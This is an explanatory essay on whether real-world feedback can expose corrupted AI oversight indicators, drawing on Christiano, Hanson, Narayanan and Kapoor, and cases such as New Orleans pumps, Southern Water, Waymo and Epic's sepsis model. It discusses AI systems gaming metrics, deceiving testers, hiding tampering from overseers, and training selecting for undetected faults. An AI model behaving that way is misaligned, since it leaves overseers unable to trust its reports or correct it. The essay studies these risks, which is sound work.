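# Can reality keep AI oversight indicators honest? Feedback from failures, markets, rivals and users

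## What is reality feedback, and what could it correct?

Reality feedback means the consequences of an activity that reach people without passing through the measurements they use to supervise it. If a bridge collapses a month after an inspector rated it sound, the collapse is reality feedback on the inspection record. This matters for AI because people supervise AI systems largely through measurements, and some researchers expect capable systems to corrupt those measurements. These researchers, here called proponents, think favourable measurements could hide a developing catastrophe. Sceptics think crashes, financial losses, rivals and annoyed customers would reveal that the measurements were wrong before a catastrophe happened.

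### Indicators and how they go wrong

An oversight indicator is a measurement, such as a test score, audit result, incident count or profit figure, that people use to judge whether an AI system or an activity it runs is going well. Divergence is the gap between an indicator's value and the condition it should track. Some divergence comes from ordinary error, such as a drifting sensor or a clerk's miscount. Indicator corruption is divergence caused by the system being measured, either intentionally or because training and selection favoured whatever looked good.

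*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why supervisors cannot drop indicators and look at the real goal instead: the goal is often impossible to observe directly, nobody can foresee every consequence of an action, and choosing between options requires a common scale. The paper opens with Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials fought a rat infestation by paying a bounty for each tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, presumably left alive to breed, and some people began farming rats.

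John and colleagues argue that pressure towards this kind of failure arises under two conditions. Rewards or survival must depend on the indicator, and there must be ways to raise it without advancing the goal. A search for higher scores then tends to find those ways, because they often take less effort than doing the job. A person may search for them deliberately, but selecting among random variations can have the same effect. If a company tries a thousand versions of a program and keeps the best scorers, it will keep any that score well only because of a quirk in the scoring method.

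In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes an executive who pays developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop writing code that raises errors, so the software fails silently. The dashboard improves, but customers are no better off, and over time probably worse off. Wentworth sees the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains an AI on people's ratings of its output. People systematically overlook some kinds of mistakes, so the training favours those mistakes, even in a system far too weak to plan a deception.

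### Christiano's slow catastrophe

The best-known account of where this could lead is the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019) by Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher. He starts by observing that someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, while someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice has no comparable measure of success. Similarly, reductions in reported crime are easier to measure than crime prevented, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. People already find the measurable goals easier to pursue, and machine learning widens the advantage because it can search through an enormous number of strategies for those that improve the measured result.

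Christiano expects people to harness this power through proxies, which then diverge from what people wanted. In his scenario, companies use profit to measure how well they serve customers, and eventually much of the profit comes from manipulation, theft and the capture of regulators. Police forces try to lower complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, and end up suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives a human precedent, CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and judge officers. Clarke reports that in one year New York's reported crime was down 80%, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%. These figures come from a podcast, so they are better used as an illustration than as a measurement.

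Christiano grants that for a while people will recognise the problems, improve the proxies and ban the worst abuses. These repairs stop working when the system becomes too complex for people to reason about directly. People must then look for repairs by trial and error, scoring each candidate against yet another easily measured target. They do get richer for a time, and informed observers disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong. A consensus that things have gone badly wrong may never form. A later post from his research group, ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, describes a more abrupt ending, in which engineers keep improving their sensors and the system works well for a long time before it fails. Clarke's main concern is lock-in, where a known problem persists because nobody is able or willing to reverse it.

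The sceptics' objection applies to the middle of this story. Even if a police force suppresses complaints, a burgled shopkeeper can still see that the stock is gone. If people keep getting evidence of that sort, they may never have to rely on proxies alone.

### Four channels

Such evidence can arrive in four ways.

Physical failure, such as a pump stopping, an aircraft crashing or a patient dying, is the most direct form of reality feedback. It reveals a hidden fault only if conditions are demanding enough for the fault to matter and someone can afterwards tell the fault from bad luck.

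Owners, lenders and insurers notice a market loss when money they expected doesn't come in. This feedback works only where somebody's money depends on the real condition. An investor who earns a return as long as the reported figure stays high doesn't lose money while it stays high, even if the real condition is poor.

Competitors gain by showing that a rival's numbers are false or by doing the job better, but they need access to the facts and a buyer who is free to switch.

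Ordinary users find that the service is worse than the official figure implies. This feedback works only if they can notice the fault and their complaints reach someone who believes them.

A feedback channel can correct a false indicator only if someone is hurt, notices the harm, identifies its cause, and can either act or persuade someone who can. The channel must also stay independent of the system that produced the indicator. If the same AI answers the complaints line and decides which complaints to pass on, the complaints that get through are just another indicator the AI controls.

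John and colleagues give the sceptics some theoretical support. They argue that market selection sets a "hard constraint" on how far a firm's internal targets can drift from its success, since a firm that rewards the wrong things for long enough may go bankrupt. Pressure towards divergence therefore does not guarantee divergence. But they add that markets may not yet have had time to correct a new trick, and that failure can be persistent and far-reaching where the supervisor itself faces little pressure, as in some public institutions.

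### A city's water pumps

Suppose a city has 500 water pumps, five at each of 100 stations, and puts an AI system in charge of maintaining them. The system schedules tests, orders repairs and reports the share of pumps in good order. It reports 98%, but the true figure is 90%.

The eight-point difference amounts to 40 pumps. The report implies that 10 of the city's pumps are faulty when 50 are, and nobody has ordered repairs for the other 40.

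The gap could come from an ordinary-looking rule, such as counting a pump as sound if it was unavailable on its test day. Among many versions of the scheduling software, one might happen to take doubtful pumps out of service on their test days. The city would keep that version because it scores best. A more capable system could understand the rule and exploit it on purpose, and the report would show the same 98%.

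Demand determines whether the pumps themselves reveal the faults. If the faults are scattered at random, the number of stations that cannot meet demand is roughly as follows.

| Pumps each station needs | Stations falling short if 98% of pumps work | Stations falling short if 90% work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | fewer than 0.1 | fewer than 0.1 |
| 3 of 5 | fewer than 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.3 | 8 |
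| 5 of 5 | 10 | 41 |

On a mild day, when each station needs only two pumps, spare capacity hides the difference between the city with 50 faults and the city with 10. In a heatwave, when every station needs four, about eight stations fall short, while the report would lead engineers to expect none or one. That gap is a strong signal, but a mayor who blames the heat instead of comparing the two numbers will learn nothing from it. In practice, faults are also unlikely to be scattered at random. If the neglected pumps are concentrated at a few old stations, those stations will fail sooner, and officials may well treat the problem as local.

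Market feedback is weak here. Households cannot switch to another water network, and if a contractor runs the AI and the city pays by the reported percentage, the contractor earns more from a reported 98% than it would from the true figure. But if an insurer covers the city against supply failures, its losses depend on how the pumps actually perform. It could raise its premium after a run of claims, though it too would have to work out why they were rising.

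A competing maintenance firm has a good motive to find the 40 faults. If the city lets it test 50 pumps chosen at random, it should find about five bad ones, when only one would be expected from the official figure. Without access to the stations, the firm can only voice a suspicion, as any losing bidder might.

On a hot afternoon, users at the top of a hill notice low water pressure. They can report it, but they can't tell whether a pump has failed or a main is leaking. On most days, the weather is mild and they have nothing to report.

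The eight-point gap can go unnoticed for a long time and then become obvious within hours. Something similar happened in New Orleans in August 2017, with drainage pumps rather than AI. After 9.4 inches of rain fell in three hours, officials said repeatedly that all 24 pumping stations were working at full capacity. Three days after the flood, they told the city council that 14 pumps had been out, according to the Associated Press' *Hot words after New Orleans flood, pump problems revealed*. A year later, WRKF (2018), a public radio station, put the number at 18, so the first correction was also too low. Fox 8 Live (2017) gave the city's total as 120 pumps, which means 85% to 88% were working, not the 100% officials had claimed. Before officials admitted the failures, residents, who were the system's users, had correctly insisted that the pumps could not all be running, according to the local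 report *New Orleans cleans up from massive flood; city admits pumps were down*.

That is a fair success for the sceptics, because physical failure and angry residents exposed a false claim in three days, and senior officials lost or left their jobs. But the correction came only after houses had flooded, and it took a storm so severe that forecasters put the chance of one in any year at 1 to 2%.

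Southern Water, an English utility, shows that manipulation of an indicator can go on for years. Its sampling programme counted a treatment works as compliant if no treated wastewater was flowing when the sampler arrived. Ofwat (2019), the economic regulator for water in England and Wales, found that between 2010 and 2017 staff predicted the sampling dates and stopped the flow, for instance by sending wastewater to another site in tankers. The company later judged that 170 of 584 "no flow" events were probably artificial. For 2013–14 it had reported 5 failing works out of 298, which it later restated as up to 12. With 12 failures, the compliance rate falls only from 98.3% to 96.0%, even though the number of failures more than doubles.

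None of the four channels plays much part in Ofwat's account of how the practice came to light. The Environment Agency was already investigating Southern Water's compliance data when Ofwat demanded documents, and the company found the evidence while searching staff emails to answer that demand. By then some of the physical evidence had faded. Southern Water told Ofwat that the environmental effect of a spill becomes harder to assess over time, because inspectors normally judge it by visiting when it happens and looking for signs such as dead fish.

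### The claim at issue

Sceptics sometimes defend the modest claim that errors eventually come out. This claim sets no limit on how long an error lasts or how large it grows first. It holds even if a city discovers its 50 faulty pumps after twenty years, during a fire. Proponents can accept the claim for most errors. Wentworth, for example, agrees that hidden problems sometimes become public, but adds that this usually happens after the disaster.

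The claim that would answer the proponents is that a large divergence cannot go unnoticed for long. More precisely, people will detect any gap above a certain size within a certain period, and both the size and the period are small enough that they can still repair the damage. For the pumps, that might mean that an eight-point gap never lasts longer than one summer.

In Walkerton, Ontario, the modest claim held but the stronger one failed. According to the Walkerton Inquiry's *Summary of the Report*, the town's water operators used too little chlorine and made false entries in the daily records "for years" before *E. coli* contaminated the water in May 2000. The inquiry found that when government investigators arrived, the operators altered the daily sheets to hide that the system had run without chlorination. The truth still came out, but only after years of false records and an outbreak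 of disease. The inquiry concluded that daily chlorine measurements at a single well would very likely have made the outbreak substantially smaller.

A long list of exposed frauds therefore gives little support to the sceptics' case, and it omits frauds that nobody exposed. The useful facts about each case are how large the gap was when people found it, how long it had existed, and what they lost in discovering it.

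## Why do sceptics think large divergence cannot stay hidden?

To show that people will find a large divergence in time, sceptics need a chain of steps leading from the divergence to its repair. Assembled from several writers, the argument has six premises:

1. A large divergence does real harm in the ordinary run of events, whatever the indicator reads.
2. Some of the harm reaches people by routes that the system does not control.
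3. Those people, or others whom they tell, trace the harm to the system.
4. Somebody with the power to correct the system loses enough from the fault to use that power.
5. The correction removes the fault itself, and not only the signs that gave it away.
6. All this happens before the damage grows past repair.

People don't have to notice, trace and correct a fault at the first attempt. A fault that persists keeps doing harm, which gives them new chances to notice it, and a larger gap between an indicator and reality hurts more people. Suppose the chance that someone notices, traces and corrects a fault is only one in five each month. The fault then has about a 7% chance of lasting a year and a below 0.5% chance of lasting two. But this calculation assumes that each month is independent of the last. If the same cause hides a fault every time, as when Southern Water's staff repeatedly stopped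 the flow before sampling visits, people who missed it last month will probably miss it again.

### Dantzig's diet

Some sceptics argue from how people have treated earlier methods of optimisation. In the late 1940s George Dantzig, a mathematician with the US military, invented the simplex algorithm, a practical way to find the best value of a quantity under linear constraints. The first modern computers arrived at about the same time, and together they made a wide class of problems solvable. Dantzig decided to optimise his own diet, so he carefully gathered the data and told his wife to serve whatever the IBM 701 prescribed, starting with supper that night.

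The computed diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more failed rounds, he settled for a common-sense diet.

Sceptics think people normally try a powerful new method on everything, soon see where it fails, and stop using it there before it does much damage. People still care about love and justice, though an observer in 1950 might have feared they would stop because nobody could reduce either to arithmetic. Since the industrial revolution, people have relied on more and more proxies and pursued them harder, while life has generally improved.

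Proponents reply that Dantzig's computer only gave advice. He read the menu before he ate anything, so the mistake did him no harm. An autonomous system that buys the food or schedules the repairs acts before anyone has read the plan. Its operators often have to let it act to learn how it behaves, so trial and error is itself risky.

The error was also unusually easy to spot. A diet slightly short of one vitamin would have looked normal at supper and caused an illness months later that had many possible explanations. Dantzig's first repair also failed, because when he removed one absurdity, the algorithm produced another. He could stop because he knew roughly what a sensible dinner looked like without doing the calculation, whereas people in Christiano's scenario have no such knowledge to fall back on.

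A further reply is that the precedents all come from economies in which people made nearly all the decisions. If Christiano's scenario applies only once AI runs most of the economy, perhaps more than 90% of it, then there is no comparable historical case. Precedents such as Dantzig's vinegar would not count against the scenario, but its proponents would also not be expected to show much evidence in advance. Sceptics complained in 2019 that machine learning was already in wide use and that they could see no sign of the predicted decline. Some proponents pointed to social media feeds, which select posts for clicks. That example is contested, but it has proved awkward for sceptics too.

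### Hanson on agents

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson answers Christiano with the economics of delegation, in which one person, the principal, pays another, the agent, to do a job. When principals cannot see everything their agents know and do, agents can earn more than they otherwise would, and economists call this excess an agency rent. Principals may also get less of what they wanted, which is agency failure. Hanson takes Christiano to predict that, as AI becomes more capable, both will grow so fast that people end up worse off.

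Hanson finds it more plausible that losses grow roughly in line with the activity. If work worth 100 loses 10 to agency failure, then work worth 200 should lose about 20, and the principal's return rises from 90 to 180. The doubling would leave the principal worse off only if the loss rose from 10% to more than 55% of the total. Hanson knows of no support for anything like that jump in a very large academic literature.

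That literature identifies conditions that make agents harder to manage. Hanson's examples include hidden information and actions, noisy information about results, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate with each other. Greater intelligence, all else equal, is not one of the conditions. Economists typically model agents as perfectly rational and still find modest rents. Hanson asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do better with less capable ministers, and Hanson suspects the opposite. Anyone who thinks AI is radically different from other agents therefore has to argue for that view.

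Christiano replies that the scenario doesn't need extraordinary rents. People used to be the only powerful class of actors, and AI systems that collect ordinary rents for long enough become a second one. Christiano compares this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless the two countries come into conflict. Principal-agent models leave out such a conflict because they include what the agent gains from the job but not what the agent later does with it. For example, they would include a bodyguard's ordinary salary, but not the possibility that the bodyguard saves it, buys a gun and shoots the employer. This answers Hanson's objection, but it also changes what has to stay hidden. The rents could be visible in the accounts every year, as long as nobody recognises the shift in control that they make possible.

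Another limit of the models is that in nearly all of them the principal knows every action open to the agent, while the usual fear about AI is that it will find an action nobody thought of. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine that people ask to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It develops a catalyst that does so very quickly but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. A model in which the principal already knows about the catalyst excludes this danger by assumption, so the modest rents in that model are no evidence against the danger.

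The models also don't describe Hanson's young monarch very well, because although their agents are clever, their principals are usually at least as clever. A search for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, which included asking several contract theorists, found only two papers.

Sceptics argue that AI systems are easy to copy, so a principal could make several compete for a job and choose the one that keeps the least for itself. That should hold rents down, provided that the copies don't coordinate. Most of the models also assume enforceable contracts, which AI might undermine. People would presumably stop using an AI if they found that they could not enforce a contract with it, but they would first have to discover the problem.

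Hanson gives a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone turns delegation into disaster. His argument is less useful on concealment, because in these models the economist decides at the outset how much the principal can see, and indicator corruption changes that amount. An AI that makes its own reports look better hides more of its actions and makes the results harder to interpret, and both conditions are on Hanson's list.

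### Leakage and who pays for it

Other sceptics argue that AI systems would struggle to hide their tampering. For a catastrophe to arrive without warning, the systems would have to hide it so well that employers felt the poor results only after people had permanently lost control. That would be very hard even for a system more capable than any person, because the effects of tampering can show up in so many places. A program can fake the record of how well it served a customer, but the customer still doesn't come back, and the electricity bill may not match the reported workload. These sceptics expect people to notice at least some of these effects and become alarmed.

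Sceptics then ask why nobody would act on warnings. If a few researchers give warnings and everyone else ignores them because business is going well, the tampering must again be almost perfectly concealed. If managers believe the warnings but still train their systems on measured results, because rivals who do so would otherwise overtake them, they must also expect the tampering to cost them less in losses and penalties than they gain. Sceptics also question why, if many separate systems each hide their own tampering and nothing goes seriously wrong until people have lost control, anything should go wrong afterwards, unless the systems cooperate or at least tolerate each other's tampering.

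Sceptics also argue that keeping up a deception for years takes long-range planning, and that extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. Sophisticated weather models easily beat simple rules of thumb for the next few days, but their advantage fades in longer forecasts. People could also use AI tools with short-term goals to monitor systems with long-term ones. But much tampering needs no long-term plan. If a company trains an AI to write code and judges that code by what users report in the first hour after release, the training will favour code that hides problems for an hour.

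Leaks are also better evidence that a fault exists than of how large it is. Suppose AI systems tamper with records 1,000 times and hide 99% of the cases. Ten cases come to light, enough to refute a claim that tampering never happens. But a regulator who corrects those ten records leaves 990 false ones in place. To know how large the divergence is, the regulator needs an estimate of how many cases escape detection, which a random audit could provide but the ten known cases don't.

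Whether anyone pays for such an audit depends partly on who is harmed by misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intentions of its developer or user. A company that burns coal passes nearly all of the resulting climate harm to other people, so it has little reason to stop even when the evidence is overwhelming. Sceptics think misaligned AI is more like a dishonest employee, shoddy accounting or a secret shortcut on an engineering project, which companies spend money to prevent because they themselves could suffer serious losses.

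Proponents can agree that tampering will almost certainly harm the employer in some way. They reply that this gives the employer a motive to stop the incidents, but not necessarily to remove their cause. If an AI system falsifies accounts, its developer can penalise that behaviour in training, and the number of known incidents will fall. The system may have become honest, or it may have learned to avoid only the kinds of falsification that people catch. Christiano warns that training against tampering discovered late can select for tampering that nobody discovers.

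Antibiotic overuse follows a similar pattern. The patient gets better today, while resistant bacteria mostly harm other people later. If AI followed this pattern, small failures would harm employers, who could quickly suppress them, while a large failure would harm everyone. An employer might then act sensibly in its own interest and still do nothing about the danger that worries proponents.

This reply weakens the comparison with a dishonest employee but does not refute it. It holds only if developers cannot cheaply tell an honest system from one that has learned what gets caught. If they could, many would presumably pay for the test, since a hidden fault may still cost them money.

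### Proving reliable in lesser roles

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest case for premise 6, that correction comes in time. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades because a new method must first become a product, people must then adopt it, and organisations must rearrange their work around it. They think risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so each of these stages is a chance to correct mistakes.

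Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to a well-known thought experiment about an AI that pursues a goal of making paperclips until it has taken over the world's resources. They object that long before anyone gave a system such power, it "would need to demonstrate reliable performance in less critical contexts". Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. An over-literal system would therefore never reach the stage at which its mistakes could be catastrophic.

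Self-driving cars show why the process is slow. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars also improved their systems through repeated trials, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of driving and data collection could expand on the last. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the market rewarded caution. By their account, Waymo deployed conservatively and had the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber, which was notorious for its lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. They think safety helped to cause these outcomes. A handful of companies is too small a sample to confirm this, and road transport is a favourable case for their argument, since people can usually tell when a car has crashed and whose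 car it was.

Their examples of failures that testing missed are less favourable to their case. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so its predictions in testing could rely on a doctor having already suspected the disease.

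Two other failures did less harm. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers evidently had not expected. Google apparently never tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures.

Narayanan and Kapoor use such cases to explain why organisations adopt complex AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Real use exposed all three faults, as sceptics would expect, but Epic's tool reached hospital wards with a wrong validation result. When an organisation promotes a system from a minor role to a major one, it relies on some measurement of how the system performed in the minor role. If that measurement has diverged from the facts, the organisation can follow every step of the procedure and still promote a bad system.

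A good record in a minor role is also weak evidence about how a system will behave in conditions that the role never includes. If a system completes 1,000 independent tasks without a serious failure, people can be 95% confident that its failure rate on tasks of that kind is below about 0.3%. That limit doesn't apply to other kinds of task. Sydney might have got through 1,000 short conversations without trouble, and its developers still wouldn't have known how it would behave in long ones.

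The hardest case is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well because it is being tested and misbehaves once it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, and they regard it as an engineering problem that developers should handle before and during deployment. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on outside safeguards such as financial controls if detection fails. These measures are reasonable, but they are separate from the argument that a clean record in lesser roles protects people, since a deceptive system would have a clean record too.

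A 2026 case shows both the promise and the difficulty of treating cheating as an engineering problem. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors examined Google's claim that a few dozen AI agents had built an operating system for about $900. Google's team had noticed that the agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run, so it added measures against cheating and ran the task again. But Google published no analysis of whether the agents had copied existing code from the internet, and it did not release the code or the logs, so independent researchers could not check.

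Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument. They also concede that a company might be so large that its failure would do catastrophic damage before the market could punish it, and that very rapid adoption could leave regulators too far behind. They treat social media as an exception. Market forces arguably failed to align the companies' revenues with the public good, regulators acted slowly, and researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms caused. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

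Later in 2025 they restated the thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which argues that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so a system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. It also acknowledges that the harmful effects of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users, surprised most observers. This is a problem for the idea of lesser roles, because conversation looks like a minor job for an AI, but a small fault becomes a large one when hundreds of millions of people use the product. A footnote adds that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

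The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) discussed Kapoor and Narayanan's thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. By their account, he accepted its economic half but not its view of the risks. They replied that slow adoption by organisations explains why jobs change slowly, but an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt anything. Against attackers they rely on resilience, meaning defences spread across society. The same distinction matters for divergence, because gradual adoption can keep mistakes small only where a cautious organisation decides how much authority a system gets, and only while the system stays within that authority.

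### Which premise each objection disputes

Sceptics are right about a particular danger only if all six premises hold for it. Proponents are right if even one premise fails for long enough, and in an important enough activity, for the damage to become serious. Their objections dispute different premises.

| Objection | Premise in dispute |
|---|---|
| Some faults do no harm until rare conditions arrive, as when an army that has misreported its readiness goes to war | 1: a large divergence does harm in the ordinary run of events |
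| A strategic optimiser, meaning a system that models the checks it will face and acts partly to look good under them, can block or distort the evidence | 2: some harm reaches people by routes the system does not control |
| Users cannot identify the fault, or nobody believes them | 3: people trace the harm to the system |
| Owners and competitors may gain from a false number, or lack the access to disprove it | 4: somebody with the power to correct the system wants to |
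| Lock-in can keep a known problem in place | 4: somebody with the power to correct the system uses it |
| Training against discovered faults can leave the undiscovered ones in place | 5: the correction removes the fault itself |
| Some domains take years to reveal a mistake, and the gap may meanwhile pass the recovery threshold, the size beyond which people can no longer repair the damage or regain control | 6: correction comes before the damage grows past repair |

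## How long does reality take to answer in different domains?

Feedback latency is the time from a fault to its correction. It includes the time it takes for harm to appear and for people to notice it, trace it to its cause, and act. The sceptics' argument depends on people correcting a fault before the damage becomes irreparable.

Any one of the four stages can take up nearly all the time. In New Orleans, residents noticed the flood at once and officials admitted the pump failures three days later, but the broken pumps did no obvious harm until a severe storm arrived. At Southern Water, the long delay was in noticing, because for years staff kept the samples from including failing treatment works. Tracing can take longest when an illness has many possible causes, and action can take longest when a profitable industry depends on the source of the harm.

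Shortening a small part of the delay achieves little. If a regulator takes one month to notice a fault and then spends six years arguing about who must repair it, a sensor that detects the fault within a minute reduces the total delay from 73 months to about 72.

### When experience teaches the right lesson

Psychologists have studied the related question of when people learn anything reliable from experience. Gary Klein had long studied successful expert intuition, such as that of fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse, while Daniel Kahneman had mostly run experiments in which intuition failed. They set out to map their disagreement and found that they agreed most of the time. Their joint paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), sets two conditions for skilled judgement. The environment must have high validity, meaning stable relationships between identifiable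 cues and what happens next. People must also have enough opportunity to learn those relationships, through long practice and rapid, unequivocal feedback.

Neonatal nursing meets these conditions fairly well, and some nurses can recognise a life-threatening infection in an infant before the blood test comes back positive. Long-term political forecasting does not meet them, and the experts in Philip Tetlock's long study of it did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

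The conditions can hold for one part of a job but not another. Auditors may be expert at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman thinks this unevenness leads to overconfidence. Financiers and intelligence analysts get ample feedback on short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", so they can feel equally sure of both. Similarly, an engineer supervising an AI learns within minutes whether its code runs, but perhaps not for years whether it has made the software harder to repair. A hundred successful runs may make the engineer more confident that the software will be easy to repair, even though they provide no evidence of that.

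Even prompt and consistent feedback can teach the wrong lesson. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid early. He felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction, and he was always right because he was carrying the disease from patient to patient on his hands.

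Robin Hogarth calls this a wicked learning environment, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it connects each outcome to the action responsible. The 2015 paper makes the distinction more exact by comparing the setting where people learn with the setting where they apply the lesson. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. Suppose a manager hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test, and never finds out how the others would have performed. If the firm also gives its recruits excellent mentors, the test will look better than it is. Hiring more people in the same way won't help, because the larger sample still leaves out the rejected applicants.

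People who wait long enough will probably find a fault in a kind but slow environment, but they might never find it in a wicked one, because each new record contains the same mistake.

### Wentworth on broken trial and error

Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth says he thinks humanity probably survives if this loop works for AI alignment, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on cases where it fails. Familiar examples are a sudden jump in AI capability, which might leave no time for a second attempt, and an AI that might behave well to deceive its testers. Most of the essay is about simpler failures.

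A problem can be hidden, as with the executive whose developers silenced their error messages. People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking a future language model for a cheap fusion generator that anyone could build in a garage. The generator works as promised, and its owner shares the plans online. Only later do people realise that they can easily turn it into a bomb. The owner could have learned this by asking the model, but no amount of testing the device as a generator would have prompted the question.

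An obvious remedy is to have an AI suggest the questions. Wentworth replies with the example of a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. One AI adviser warns the lord that the powder will explode, and another says that the procedure lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to judge between them. He could make some powder himself, but he would be following instructions he doesn't understand from an adviser he can't trust. Still, he could settle this dispute at little risk by throwing a pinch of powder on a fire, which weakens the example. The argument is stronger where no small test reveals the danger.

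People who can't judge technical work usually ask an expert, but then they have to tell good experts from bad ones. Wentworth thinks non-experts are poor at this in most fields, which can make a fault slower to trace even after everyone agrees that something is wrong. Wentworth's essay also discusses harm that takes years to appear, such as the harm from leaded petrol.

### Driverless cars

Car crashes give about the fastest feedback there is, because the harm appears in a second and people at the scene can see which car was involved. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, requires companies to report some driverless crashes within five days of learning about them and others monthly.

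These reports let outsiders check a company's own numbers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports a calculation by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles to June 2026. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would typically report to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS, 2026). On this evidence, Waymo's favourable indicator is broadly true.

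But the institute published its analysis in July 2026, more than eighteen months after the period it covered. The researchers first had to remove hundreds of duplicate records and incidents that weren't real crashes. They judged that people would probably have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate other companies' crash rates. The institute's president said the present system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

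A regulator can therefore learn of a single crash within days and still need years to show that the crash rate has changed. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, adds that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so many of the recorded miles may come from a system that no longer exists. The problem is worse for deaths because they are so rare. Suppose human driving causes one death per 100 million miles, a round number close to the American rate. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death, which is more than Waymo's entire record to June 2026.

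Waymo's freeway problems in 2026 involved no such statistics. On 11 April, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone, and five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing them the next day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company restricted freeway driving while it made changes. But on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco area drove between lane closure cones, and on 8 June Waymo decided on a recall, according to The Washington Times (2026). The recall covered nearly 3,900 cars, and Waymo updated their software to keep them out of construction zones, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo had paused freeway rides nationwide in May and gradually resumed them from late July.

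On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure near Burlingame, California. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California restricted the company's freeway permit on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said nobody was hurt.

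Waymo took nine days to begin its review, and California took six days to respond to the November closure incident. But 208 days after the first event, and after a recall, Waymo had not fixed the cause, and its cars were still entering construction zones.

The case still supports the sceptics on an important point, because people acted on near misses, which crash statistics would have left out, and stopped the service before a serious accident. When people can halt a system without losing much, as they can with a taxi service, they don't need to repair it quickly to limit the harm.

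### Hospital prediction

Doctors learn less from outcomes. Patients who develop sepsis are often very ill already, and some die despite good care, so a death after a missed alert can be hard to distinguish from other deaths on the ward.

In June 2021, University of Michigan researchers led by Andrew Wong published an outside test of Epic's sepsis model, the tool with the misleading antibiotic input. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it at the time. The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays, the earliest from December 2018. The usual score for such a model is the probability that it rates a random patient with sepsis as higher-risk than a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis.

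The hospitals already had the facts they needed, because their records contained both the alerts and the diagnoses. But nobody compared them and published the result until two and a half years after the first hospital stay in the study.

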